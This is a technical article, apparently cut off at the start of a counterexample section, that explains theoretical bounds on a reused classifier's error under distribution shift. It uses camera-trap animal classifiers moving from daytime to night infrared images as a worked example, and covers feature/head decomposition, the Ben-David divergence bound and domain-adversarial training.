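# Bounding target risk when a proxy-trained model is reused: feature alignment, head mismatch and distribution shift

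## The problem: a reused model, a changed distribution and the risk to be bounded

Transfer learning is the part of machine learning concerned with reusing a model in a new setting. Ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, assumes that later inputs come from the same probability distribution as the training examples, but often they do not. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter that a user trains on a corporate mailbox and then installs at home, where it may misclassify personal emails as spam. The survey covers domain adaptation, the form of transfer learning in which the task stays the same but the data change, usually with many labelled examples from the old setting and few or none from the new one.

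Most modern classifiers and language models consist of a large network that turns an input into a list of numbers and a small last layer that turns those numbers into a prediction. Developers often keep one part and replace the other. If the reused model then makes more errors, the cause may be the network, the last layer or the new data. Many of the bounds, or upper limits, on a reused model's error have one term for the network's numbers and another for the last layer.

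### Risk, features, head and shift

Suppose that ecologists have a classifier that identifies the animal in a photograph from a camera trap, a camera triggered by heat or motion. The classifier was trained on labelled daytime photographs, and they now want to use it on night images. The distribution of its labelled training data is the proxy distribution, D_P. The distribution on which the ecologists will use it, and on which its errors matter, is the target distribution, D_T. Both are distributions over pairs (x, y) of an image and the correct species. Domain adaptation papers such as Kouw and Loog's *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) call them the source and target domains.

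A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad the prediction f(x) is when the truth is y. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong species and 0 for the right one. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a stated distribution, so the target risk is

R_T(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D_T.

With the 0–1 loss, a target risk of 0.25 means that the classifier names the wrong animal in one night image out of four.

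Daytime images are in colour and most night images are greyscale infrared, according to *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026). In *SatoyamaCT*, Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) assembled 12,642 animal images from camera traps in three Japanese regions, about 76% of them in night infrared. A model trained on daytime colour images found 63% of the sika deer in infrared images, and one trained on infrared images found 75% of the deer in colour images. Neither figure alone shows how much the change in image type reduced recall, because that also requires the model's recall on the kind of images it was trained on.

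Classifiers can do worse in new places as well as in new light. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) measured an error of 19% at cameras that had supplied training images and 41% at other cameras in the same part of the American Southwest. Classifiers have improved since, but the macro-F1 score (an average over species that gives rare ones equal weight) of the one in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) fell from 0.99 on held-out images like those it was trained on to 0.90 on outside datasets. Part of that drop may come from the separate animal detector, which only the outside test included. The most common errors were still between similar species, often in infrared images taken at night.

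Such a model first computes a vector of features φ(x), also called the representation, from the image x. Its last layer, the head h, then maps the features to a prediction and is usually linear. The whole predictor is written h∘φ, and the reused daytime classifier is h_P∘φ_P.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. Night images are plausibly a case of this, because a deer is labelled a deer at any hour. Under conditional shift, the rule linking features to labels differs between proxy and target. A feature map that discards the wrong information can turn covariate shift in the images into conditional shift in the features, making an otherwise harmless change harmful. Suppose φ_P keeps only whether the animal's coat is reddish, and by day nine in ten animals without a reddish coat are raccoon dogs. In infrared night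 images every coat is grey, so deer also fall into the group without a reddish coat, and the share of raccoon dogs in that group drops. The same feature value now goes with a different mix of species, although no image has changed its label.

In label shift, the frequencies of the species change but each species looks the same as before. Real cases mix these kinds of shift. In the camera-trap data of *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, illumination, colour, background and the relative frequencies of animals all vary between cameras.

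### The hybrid predictor

Let h_T∘φ_T be a good target predictor, for example a classifier trained on plenty of labelled night images. Comparing its target risk with the reused model's shows how much worse the reused model is, but not how much of the gap comes from the features and how much from the head. To separate the two contributions, we build a third predictor that combines one model's features with the other's head.

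Plugging φ_P straight into h_T would usually give nonsense. Two networks can hold the same information in different coordinates, so that the number that tracks antlers stands third in one feature vector and fortieth in the other. An alignment map W, often a rotation, carries the features of the reused model into the coordinates that h_T expects. The hybrid is h_T∘W∘φ_P, and its risk is the hybrid risk. Adding and subtracting that risk changes nothing:

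R_T(h_P∘φ_P) = R_T(h_T∘φ_T) + [R_T(h_T∘W∘φ_P) − R_T(h_T∘φ_T)] + [R_T(h_P∘φ_P) − R_T(h_T∘W∘φ_P)]

In the first bracket the head is h_T throughout and only the features change. In the second, φ_P supplies the features throughout and only the head changes, from h_T∘W to h_P. No number exceeds its absolute value, so

R_T(h_P∘φ_P) ≤ R_T(h_T∘φ_T) + |R_T(h_T∘W∘φ_P) − R_T(h_T∘φ_T)| + |R_T(h_P∘φ_P) − R_T(h_T∘W∘φ_P)|.

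By the triangle inequality, with the hybrid's risk as the intermediate point, the target risk of the reused model is at most the risk of the good target model plus a feature difference and a head difference, all measured on the target distribution. The argument assumes nothing about the networks, the loss or the map W, though a poor W will usually make the feature difference large. *PRISM* (Lin and Sun, 2026) starts from the same step for language models, with W restricted to orthogonal maps.

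For example, the good model might have a risk of 0.10 on night images, the hybrid 0.16 and the reused classifier 0.25. The feature difference is then 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 and the head difference is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The right-hand side of the inequality is 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.25, exactly the reused classifier's risk. It exceeds that risk when the hybrid's risk lies outside the interval between the other two. If the hybrid's risk were 0.30, the feature difference would be 0.20 and the head difference 0.05, so the right-hand side would be 0.35 while the reused classifier's risk was still 0.25.

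### The split depends on the path

Nothing forces the choice of that hybrid. One can equally give the night model's features, carried into the daytime model's coordinates, to the daytime head h_P. Let this predictor have a risk of 0.12. All four combinations then have a risk on night images:

| | Night head h_T | Daytime head h_P |
|---|---|---|
| Night features φ_T | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Daytime features φ_P | 0.16 | 0.25 |

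Going from the good model to the reused one through the upper right cell, the head accounts for 0.02 and the features for 0.13. Through the lower left cell, the head accounted for 0.09 and the features for 0.06. The total is 0.15 both times, but the head is the larger problem only on the second path and hardly matters on the first. This happens because the head and features interact, so the daytime head does much more harm on bad features than on good ones. The difference, 0.09 − 0.02 = 0.07, is added to the share of whichever part the path changes last.

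Forecasters in banks have the same difficulty. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes how analysts explain the difference between two forecasts by replacing one input at a time and rerunning the system. The shares always add up to the total difference, but they depend on the order of replacement. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, removes this dependence by averaging each input's share over all orders. For the table, it assigns (0.06 + 0.13)/2 = 0.095 to the features and (0.09 + 0.02)/2 = 0.055 to the head. These averages don't show how much a particular repair would save. Ecologists who must keep the daytime features and can replace only the head need the lower row, where the right head saves 0.09. If they must keep the head and can replace the network, they need the right-hand column, where the saving is 0.13.

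The 0.09 may overstate the excess risk due to the features, because h_T suits the night model's features and another head might work better on φ_P than h_T∘W does. If the best head on the daytime features reached a risk of 0.13, replacing the head would reduce the risk by 0.12, and only 0.03 of the excess risk would be due to the features. The hybrid's excess risk is therefore an upper bound on the excess risk due to the reused model's features when the head can be chosen freely.

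### Features, head and data

Every entry in the table is a risk on night images, so the entries differ only in the model used. Suppose the daytime classifier errs on 5% of daytime photographs. Its risk then rises from 0.05 by day to 0.25 at night, even though its weights are unchanged. The drop from 0.25 to 0.10 comes from changing the model while the images stay the same.

In the literature, "feature difference" can mean that two networks compute different vectors from the same image, or that one network produces different distributions of vectors for day images and night images. The hybrid argument concerns the first kind of difference, while most domain adaptation bounds concern the second.

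Inoshita and colleagues changed all three things, with regions in place of hours of the day. They held out one region at a time and trained on the other two. In Wakayama, the hardest region, a simple rule that assigns each image to the nearest average species vector reached an accuracy of 0.492 on features from BioCLIP, a network pretrained on biological images. A trained linear head reached 0.593 on the same features and 0.803 on features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. The other two regions stayed easier under every combination, and Inoshita and colleagues conclude that the regional gap is inherent in the data. That is a fair reading of the gap, which shrank only from 0.235 to 0.162 with the DINOv2 features. But the risk in Wakayama, which is what matters to someone who works there, fell by about half, from 0.407 to 0.197.

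The Shapley rule can also divide the part due to the data. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses it to attribute a model's change in performance between two distributions to separate mechanisms in the data, so that a mechanism that did not shift receives a share of zero.

The word "proxy" has two meanings in this field. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) use it for a distribution that approximates the real data, such as the output of an image generator, from which they draw extra training images. They then ask how much a fixed classifier's robustness differs between the two distributions. For Lin and Sun, the proxy is a compressed or further trained variant of a language model, the target is the original model, and both run on the same data. Their target is therefore the model that came first, whereas the ecologists' target is the distribution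 that comes later. Below, "proxy" and "target" refer to distributions unless followed by "model".

### Why proxy data alone are not enough

Every risk in the table is an average over labelled night images, so the ecologists cannot compute any of the four without night labels. Neither more daytime photographs nor unlabelled night images are enough by themselves. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a strong form of this. Even with exact knowledge of both the proxy distribution of images and labels and the target distribution of images, the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is determined if and only if assumptions about the shift single out one rule p_T(y | x) for the labels of target images.

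Labelled source data and unlabelled target data are not enough to determine the target risk, as a small example shows. Daytime images are half deer and half boar, and 90% of deer and 30% of boar have a tall outline. A classifier that labels tall outlines "deer" and the rest "boar" errs on 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20 of daytime images. At night, 78% of the unlabelled images have tall outlines. If this is covariate shift, a tall outline still belongs to a boar with probability 0.25 and any other outline to a deer with probability 0.125, as by day, and the night risk is 0.78 × 0.25 + 0.22 × 0.125 ≈ 0.22. If it is label shift, 80% of the night animals are deer, each species looks as it did by day, and the night risk is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.14. Both assumptions fit all the available data, but the night risk is higher than the daytime risk under the first and lower under the second.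 Garg and colleagues make the same point with a pair of bell curves and conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy works for both kinds of shift.

Under covariate shift, the target risk can be computed from proxy data only when the daytime photographs cover the night ones. One can then weight the loss on each daytime example by p_T(x)/p_P(x), the factor by which such an image is more common at night, and the average weighted loss equals the target risk. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) extends this result, under further conditions, to proxy data in which only a selected part has labels. But colour photographs contain no infrared images, so p_P(x) is zero for the infrared night images and their weights are undefined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general argument that if some set of inputs has probability zero under the proxy and positive probability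 under the target, two target problems can agree on all proxy data and have opposite labels on that set, so no learner with only proxy data can do well on both. The Japanese hare in the SatoyamaCT images is an extreme instance, because all of its images were taken at night.

Garg and colleagues propose a practical estimator that finds a confidence threshold on labelled proxy data and predicts target accuracy as the share of target images above that threshold. In their tests, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Their theorem shows that it must fail for some shifts, so these results are evidence only about the shifts they tested. The method still relies on an unstated assumption about the shift.

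### From a distance between features to a difference in loss

The bracketed differences need labels, but an upper limit on them may need only images. The tool is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steep a function is. If a road never climbs more than 5 metres per 100 metres, two points on it that are 200 metres apart differ in height by at most 10 metres, whatever the road does in between. In the same way, if the loss under the head h_T has Lipschitz constant K, then moving a feature vector from u to v changes the loss by at most K times the distance between u and v. Averaged over night images, this gives

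|R_T(h_T∘W∘φ_P) − R_T(h_T∘φ_T)| ≤ K · E‖Wφ_P(x) − φ_T(x)‖.

The right-hand side contains no labels. To compute it, we run the same night images through both networks and measure the distance between the two vectors after alignment.

The 0–1 loss has no such constant, since a tiny movement across the border between "deer" and "boar" can change it from 0 to 1. These bounds therefore use a smoother loss, commonly the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct species. A linear head has one vector per species and scores each species by the dot product of its vector and the features. For the cross-entropy, K can be the largest distance between two species vectors. If that distance is 2 and the aligned features lie 0.1 apart on average, the hybrid's cross-entropy exceeds the good model's by at most 0.2. A limit on the cross-entropy also limits the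 error rate, because every misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, about 0.69.

The bound's usefulness depends on K and on where the features moved. K describes the steepest case, and for most images the loss is much flatter. Distance also counts movement in directions that don't affect any score, so two networks can have very different features and still make identical predictions. With an average distance of 3 in the same example, the limit on the increase in cross-entropy is 6, which translates into a limit on the error rate far above 1. That limit is valid but vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 1. The head difference can be treated similarly, using the distance between the two heads' scores for the same features instead of the distance between feature vectors.

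All this assumes that φ_T exists. Lin and Sun can measure every quantity in their bound because they have both language models. The ecologists can't do this, since they have a daytime classifier but no night model. The older theory for their situation compares the distributions of day and night features and adds the error of the best single head for both.

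## The classical bound: proxy error, feature divergence and the best shared head

The ecologists have a daytime classifier, the labelled photographs behind it and a large stock of unlabelled night images. The standard theorem for this situation bounds the classifier's night error by a sum: its daytime error, a measure of how much day and night images differ, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proved a first version in 2007. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the version that became standard:

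R_T(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_P, D_T) + λ.

Here h is any classifier from a class H, such as all the classifiers one network can represent with different weights. The theorem covers tasks with two labels, so suppose the task is to tell deer from boar. The risks R_P and R_T use the 0–1 loss, so they are error rates. The divergence d_HΔH and the joint error λ need more explanation.

### Disagreement between classifiers

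Ben-David and colleagues also prove a bound that compares day with night using the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of images. Finite samples from arbitrary distributions are not enough to estimate this distance accurately, and it also counts differences that are irrelevant to the task. For example, greyscale images are almost absent by day and make up nearly all images at night, so the distance is close to its maximum even if the classifier ignores colour and works equally well on both.

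The HΔH-divergence counts only differences that could matter to classifiers in H. Two classifiers h and h′ disagree on an image if they give it different labels. Write R_P(h, h′) for the share of daytime images on which they disagree and R_T(h, h′) for the share of night images. Then

d_HΔH(D_P, D_T) = 2 · sup |R_P(h, h′) − R_T(h, h′)|,

where the supremum, in effect the maximum, runs over all pairs h, h′ in H. The symbol HΔH stands for the collection of all such regions of disagreement. If some pair disagrees on 4% of daytime images and 24% of night images, half the divergence is at least 0.20. Half the divergence always lies between 0 and 1, and no pair's disagreement rate can change by more than that between day and night. If every classifier in H ignores colour, the change from colour to greyscale adds nothing to it. Disagreement also requires no labels, because it compares two classifiers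 with each other and not with the truth.

### The proof

Let h* be the classifier in H with the smallest sum of daytime and night error. That sum is the joint error, λ = R_P(h*) + R_T(h*).

The proof needs one fact about disagreement. If a and b give an image different labels, then any third labelling c differs from at least one of them, so the disagreement rate of a and b is at most that of a and c plus that of c and b. The true labels can be one of the three. Applied to night images, with h* as the intermediate labelling, this gives

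R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + R_T(h, h*).

The last quantity is a disagreement rate at night. Replacing it by the same pair's rate by day costs at most half the divergence:

R_T(h, h*) ≤ R_P(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH(D_P, D_T).

By day the true labels can be the intermediate labelling, so

R_P(h, h*) ≤ R_P(h) + R_P(h*).

Substituting each line into the one before leaves R_P(h), half the divergence, and R_P(h*) + R_T(h*), which is λ.

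The argument doesn't need to assume covariate shift or label shift. Its loosest step is usually replacing the disagreement between h and h* on night data with their disagreement on day data. Because h* is unknown, the divergence bounds the change in disagreement for the worst pair of classifiers in the class, not just for h and h*. Later versions fix h and take the worst case over the other classifier only.

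The 2007 theorem used a different divergence, d_H, which compares how often a single classifier assigns the label "deer" by day and at night. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues replaced it with half of d_HΔH in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, describing this as a small correction. A small example shows why the theorem needed it. Suppose every image has two features, each either high or low. By day the two always match, with half the images high on both. At night they are always opposite, with half the images high on the first. Classifier a labels an image "deer" if the first feature is high, and classifier b does so if the second is high. Each labels half the images "deer" by day and half at night, so with H = {a, b} the divergence d_H is 0. But a and b agree on every daytime image and disagree on every night image, so half of d_HΔH is 1. If b is always right, λ is 0 and a has an error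 of 0 by day and 1 at night, but the 2007 formula would bound a's night error at 0.

### The bound for a fixed representation

Nothing in the proof depends on x being an image. If a fixed network φ first turns each image into features, H becomes a class of heads and the bound reads

R_T(h∘φ) ≤ R_P(h∘φ) + ½ d_HΔH(φ(D_P), φ(D_T)) + λ_φ,

where φ(D) is the distribution of the feature vectors of images from D, and λ_φ is the smallest value of R_P(h∘φ) + R_T(h∘φ) over all heads h in H. Half the divergence is the feature term, which compares day and night features from the same network. The joint error λ_φ is the nearest thing to a head term, although it doesn't depend on the head in use. It is the error that remains when a single head on these features has to serve both day and night. A poor daytime head raises R_P instead.

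The previous section's tall-outline example is small enough to compute every term. φ(x) records only whether the animal's outline is tall, so four heads are possible: always deer, always boar, tall means deer, and tall means boar. The reused head is "tall means deer", with a daytime error of 0.20. Any two heads disagree on no images, all images, only the tall outlines, or only the others. Tall outlines make up 60% of daytime images and 78% of night images, so half the divergence is 0.78 − 0.60 = 0.18. The night labels are unknown. They might follow covariate shift or label shift, or the outlines might be reversed, so that at night every boar has a tall outline and no deer does.

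| Labels at night | λ_φ | Bound | True night error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Label shift | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Outlines reversed | 0.72 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The daytime error and half the divergence add up to 0.38 in every row, because they depend only on data that the ecologists have. Without λ_φ, this sum is not an upper bound on the true error, which is 1 in the last row. With λ_φ, the bound holds in every row but is loose. Under label shift, for example, "tall means deer" is also the best shared head, so its daytime error of 0.20 is counted twice, once as R_P and once inside λ_φ.

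### Why the joint error needs target labels

Estimating λ requires target labels, because it depends on how well a classifier does on the target. Ben-David and colleagues point out in the 2010 paper that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a classifier. In their own experiments, on positive and negative product reviews, they treat λ as negligible and leave it out. Their reason is plausible for that task, since words of praise and complaint mean much the same in a review of a book and of a frying pan, so a single good classifier probably exists.

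In ordinary learning, a large training sample gives some protection against a bad choice of H, because if no classifier in H suits the task, the training error stays high and the developer notices. Ben-David and colleagues (2007) observe that this protection disappears in domain adaptation, where H can fit the labels perfectly on the proxy and not at all on the target. Blitzer and colleagues mention the extreme case where each input's target label is the opposite of its proxy label. The proxy data then determine every target label, but a classifier that is good on one distribution is bad on the other. If the inputs have the same distribution, λ is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

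Later bounds have the same problem. In their table of adaptation bounds, Redko and colleagues mark about two thirds of the entries as containing a term that cannot be estimated. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, note that λ can be very pessimistic under conditional shift and can be replaced by the smaller of two errors: that of the proxy's labelling rule on the target, and that of the target's labelling rule on the proxy. Computing either error still requires target labels.

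### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

The feature term, by contrast, needs only unlabelled images. Take equally many daytime and night images and train a domain classifier g, whose task is to tell night (g = 1) from day (g = 0). Its error is

e = ½ [Pr_P(g = 1) + Pr_T(g = 0)],

and since Pr_T(g = 0) = 1 − Pr_T(g = 1), this rearranges to

Pr_T(g = 1) − Pr_P(g = 1) = 1 − 2e.

The left-hand side is the difference between the probabilities of the region "g = 1" at night and by day. If this region can be any set on which two heads disagree, or the complement of one, the largest such difference is half the divergence. The divergence therefore equals 2(1 − 2e), where e is the smallest error that any such g achieves. Researchers call the value computed from a trained domain classifier's error the proxy A-distance. Here "proxy" means "stand-in" and does not refer to the proxy distribution.

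Suppose that the daytime error is 0.05, the domain classifier errs on 35% of images and λ is 0.04. The divergence is 2(1 − 0.70) = 0.60, and the bound is 0.05 + 0.60/2 + 0.04 = 0.39. A domain classifier that errs on half the images would give a bound of 0.09, and one that never errs would give 1.09, which is vacuous. With the same daytime error and λ, the bound falls below 0.5 only if the domain classifier errs on more than 29.5% of images. On raw images it would almost never err, because infrared and colour pictures are easy to tell apart. The bound can therefore be useful only for features that hide most of that difference.

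The 0.39 in this calculation isn't a guarantee, because a trained domain classifier can miss part of the divergence. First, a linear domain classifier may be unable to match the region where two linear heads disagree, because it splits the feature space with one flat boundary and that region is a pair of wedges between two boundaries. In the example with two features, a and b each have a domain error of 0.5, but the rule "the two features differ" separates night from day perfectly. Second, finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard (no known efficient method does it in general), so practitioners minimise a smoother loss and may end with more errors than necessary. Both problems make e too large and the estimated divergence too small. If some pair of heads in the example could separate day from night with an error of 0.25, half the divergence would be 0.50 and the bound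 0.59.

*Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Saito, Watanabe and colleagues, 2017) reverses the relation, giving d_H as an upper bound on d_HΔH. The two-feature example, where d_H is 0 and d_HΔH is 2, disproves this bound, which would have made the estimate conservative.

The divergence and λ also depend on the class of heads. Redko and colleagues compare a linear domain classifier with a curved one on two mixed samples. The linear one cannot separate the samples and the curved one separates them fairly well, so the two give very different values for the divergence. A richer class of heads therefore raises the divergence, but it lowers λ because it is more likely to contain a head that suits both distributions.

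### Does the estimate track the error?

In the 2007 paper, Ben-David and colleagues tested the idea on part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on. They trained on 100 tagged sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, measured the error on biomedical abstracts, and estimated the distance between the two kinds of text using half a million unlabelled words of each. They compared three representations: the original set of about three million word features, a random projection of these onto 200 numbers, and structural correspondence learning, which builds 200 features from how often each word feature occurs with "pivot" features common in both kinds of text.

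| Representation | Training loss | Proxy A-distance | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 0.253 |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.561 |
| Structural correspondence | 0.070 | 0.211 | 0.216 |

The random projection and structural correspondence learning have almost the same distance, with domain classifiers that err on about 44% and 45% of words, but the random projection has more than twice the target error. It mixes the two kinds of text by discarding most of what a tagger needs. With the original features, a domain classifier errs on only 5% of words and half the distance is 0.90, yet the tagger errs on just 25% of words. The divergence by itself is therefore a poor predictor of target error. Adding the training loss to half the distance gives 0.90 for the original features, 0.37 for the random projection and 0.18 for structural correspondence learning.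 This sum correctly identifies the best representation but still ranks the random projection ahead of the original features, which have lower target error. Three representations are also very few for judging a theory.

The product reviews give somewhat better support. Blitzer and colleagues trained on reviews of books, DVDs, electronics or kitchen appliances and tested on reviews of clothing. A related estimate of distance, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.78 for books, 0.715 for DVDs, 0.447 for electronics and 0.336 for kitchen appliances, and more distant products gave a higher error on clothing. The distance alone exceeds one half for books and DVDs, so the bound would be too large to usefully limit the error, but the estimate still worked for choosing which labelled data to reuse.

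### The price of finite samples

So far the bound concerns whole distributions. In practice there are m′ unlabelled examples from each, and the theorem of 2010 adds a term for this:

4 √[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′].

The bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of samples. Here d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For linear heads on k features, d = k + 1. The term is needed because a flexible enough domain classifier can separate any two small samples, even from the same distribution, by fitting chance differences between them.

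Each review had 1,600 features, so d = 1,601, and each product had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews. With δ = 0.05 and m′ = 5,000, the term is about 9.7, nearly ten times the largest possible error. Reducing it to 0.05 would take roughly 420 million reviews of each product. Ben-David and colleagues say they have far too little data for meaningful numbers, and instead use the theorem to predict the shape of error curves. Measuring the proxy error on the training sample rather than the whole proxy distribution adds another term of the same kind.

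The same paper also covers a learner that has some target labels and minimises a weighted mix of target and proxy error. The best weight depends on d and on the distance A between the distributions. Once the number of labelled target examples exceeds d/A², the bound is smallest when the learner ignores the proxy data, however much there is. For DVDs and clothing, A = 0.715 and the threshold is 3,130 labelled clothing reviews.

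### Other losses and other divergences

Many predictions are not labels. If the ecologists estimate an animal's weight, they care about how far off the estimate is, and the share of exact matches is useless. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, therefore define the discrepancy distance for a general loss L:

disc_L(D_P, D_T) = max |E_P[L(h(x), h′(x))] − E_T[L(h(x), h′(x))]|,

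again over all pairs in H. For weights and absolute error, it is the largest change between day and night in the average gap, in kilograms, between two predictors' estimates. For the 0–1 loss it equals half the HΔH-divergence. Mansour and colleagues also replace the VC dimension with the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well H can fit random labels on the actual sample. Since this depends on the data, it can be much smaller than a worst case over all possible inputs.

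Their bound also arranges the remaining error differently. With h_P* and h_T* as the best predictors in H for the proxy and the target, it is

R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h_T*) + R_P(h, h_P*) + disc_L(D_P, D_T) + R_P(h_P*, h_T*).

If h is the best predictor on both distributions, two of these terms vanish, leaving only its target error and the discrepancy. In the example of outlines, switching to the new bound lowers the value from 0.72 to 0.32 under label shift and from 0.80 to 0.40 under covariate shift. When the outlines are reversed, the switch raises it from 1.10 to 1.18, so neither bound is always smaller. The new bound still contains two quantities that depend on h_T*, which can't be found without target labels. It also needs a symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality. Absolute error qualifies, but squared error and cross-entropy do not.

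Mansour and colleagues then reweight the labelled proxy examples to minimise the discrepancy. Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, improved on this with a method that does not fix one set of weights in advance, and proved better bounds for it.

By the 2010s, practitioners were training networks to reduce other measures of difference, for which no such bound existed. Acuna, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning*, supplied one for the f-divergences. This family measures how far the ratio of two densities strays from 1, and it includes total variation, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and Pearson's χ². Each member comes from a convex function c with c(1) = 0. Acuna and colleagues use its conjugate, c*(t) = sup over x of [xt − c(x)], to define the discrepancy

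D(h) = sup over h′ of |E_P[ℓ(h, h′)] − E_T[c*(ℓ(h, h′))]|,

and prove that R_T(h) ≤ R_P(h) + D(h) + λ. For total variation c*(t) = t, which brings back the change in disagreement rates.

They also state, wrongly, that D(h) never exceeds the f-divergence. Wang and Mao trace the mistake to the absolute value, because a quantity's largest value can be small while its largest absolute value is big. For example, when there is no shift, the KL divergence is 0. But its conjugate is c*(t) = e^(t−1), so choosing h′ = h gives |0 − e^(−1)| ≈ 0.37. The bound remains valid, but it can add 0.37 even without any shift.

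Wang and Mao drop the absolute value and add a scaling factor to the loss. Their discrepancy is at most the true f-divergence, and for the KL divergence and losses between 0 and 1 they obtain

R_T(h) ≤ R_P(h) + √(2·D_KL(h)) + λ,

where D_KL(h) is the repaired discrepancy. It isn't necessarily tighter than the older bound. In the example of outlines D_KL(h) is about 0.073, so the square root comes to 0.38, against 0.18 for half the HΔH-divergence. Its advantage is that it matches what the training methods compute, since Acuna and colleagues had already left out the absolute value in their own algorithm. In Wang and Mao's experiments on three standard benchmarks, training with the repaired discrepancy gave higher accuracy than the original algorithm.

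### From the bound to a training method

Two of the bound's three parts can be estimated from available data, and both depend on the network φ. This suggests training φ to make them small together. Ben-David and colleagues proposed this as future work in 2007, and domain-adversarial training, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015, became the best-known way to do it.

The method has a feature network φ, a label head h and a domain classifier g. During training, φ and h learn to label daytime photographs correctly. At the same time g learns to tell day features from night features, while φ changes in the opposite direction, so as to increase g's error. With β as a weight, the feature network and head minimise

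(label loss on proxy data) − β · (loss of the best domain classifier on φ's features).

If training succeeds, the head still works on daytime photographs and the domain classifier does barely better than chance on the features. Under mild assumptions, successful training reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two feature distributions.

Acuna and colleagues object that g does not depend on the label head. It responds to any difference between day and night features, even one that affects no prediction, whereas the divergence in the bound measures disagreement between heads. They replace g with a second head of the same design as h, with one output per class, and use its output for the class h predicts. With the same Jensen–Shannon divergence, this change raised average accuracy on every benchmark they tried, including two collections of object images, Office-31 (31 categories in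 three visual styles) and Office-Home (four styles).

| Average target accuracy (%) | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy training only | 76.1 | 46.1 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 82.2 | 57.6 |
| Acuna and colleagues, Jensen–Shannon | 88.8 | 66.8 |
| Acuna and colleagues, Pearson χ² | 89.2 | 68.3 |

These gains show that the recipe often works on such benchmarks, but not that the bound explains why, since nobody computed λ for the trained networks. The gains are also not uniform. On the Office-31 transfer from webcam pictures to pictures from a better camera, proxy training alone already reached 99.3%, while domain-adversarial training reached 99.1%.

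Maximum classifier discrepancy, the method of Saito and colleagues, stays closer to the definition of the HΔH-divergence. It has no domain classifier. Two heads, F₁ and F₂, start from different random weights and share the feature network. Training repeats three steps:

1. The feature network and both heads learn to label the proxy data correctly.
2. With the feature network fixed, the heads learn to disagree as much as possible on target data while still labelling the proxy data correctly.
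3. With the heads fixed, the feature network learns to make them agree on target data.

Disagreement means the average absolute difference between the probabilities that the two heads assign to each class. Saito and colleagues derive the steps from the bound. Two heads that are both accurate on the proxy can rarely disagree there, so the gap between their disagreement on the proxy and on the target nearly equals their disagreement on the target. Step 2 searches for the pair with the largest gap, and step 3 shrinks it. Restricting the search to accurate heads is reasonable because the proof requires only the pair h and h*, and both do well on the proxy when R_P(h) and λ are small. In practice, accuracy dropped significantly when step 2 omitted the proxy loss. In the comparison by Acuna and colleagues, maximum classifier discrepancy averaged 86.5% on Office-31, which fell between the averages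 for the original domain-adversarial training and their own method.

### What the training leaves uncontrolled

The theorem applies to a fixed φ, for which λ_φ is a constant. Saito and colleagues also treat λ as a constant that is low enough to ignore. But training changes φ, and λ_φ changes with it. Neither training loss keeps λ_φ small, since that would require target labels. Alignment can therefore reduce the feature term and raise λ_φ by more, even when the original images permit a perfect shared classifier. Acuna and colleagues state that they assume a negligible λ, and that this is necessary even if the two feature distributions are identical. They add that the assumption also requires similar label proportions on the proxy and the target. The ecologists have no reason to expect similar proportions, since deer and boar may be active at different hours.

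Training only partly controls the feature term. If the domain classifier performs at chance, the features may match, or the classifier may be too weak or too poorly trained to find the difference. A stronger domain classifier, trained from scratch on the finished features, is a better check than the one used in training.

Agreement between two heads has a similar weakness. Step 3 moves night images to regions of feature space where both heads give the same label, but that label may be wrong. If the features of night-time deer fall among those of daytime boar, F₁ and F₂ both label them "boar". Their disagreement is then zero, the daytime error is still low, and the whole night error is hidden in λ_φ.

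## A counterexample: identical feature distributions and total target error

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where every input is a single number and alignment moves the whole target error into λ_φ.

### The example

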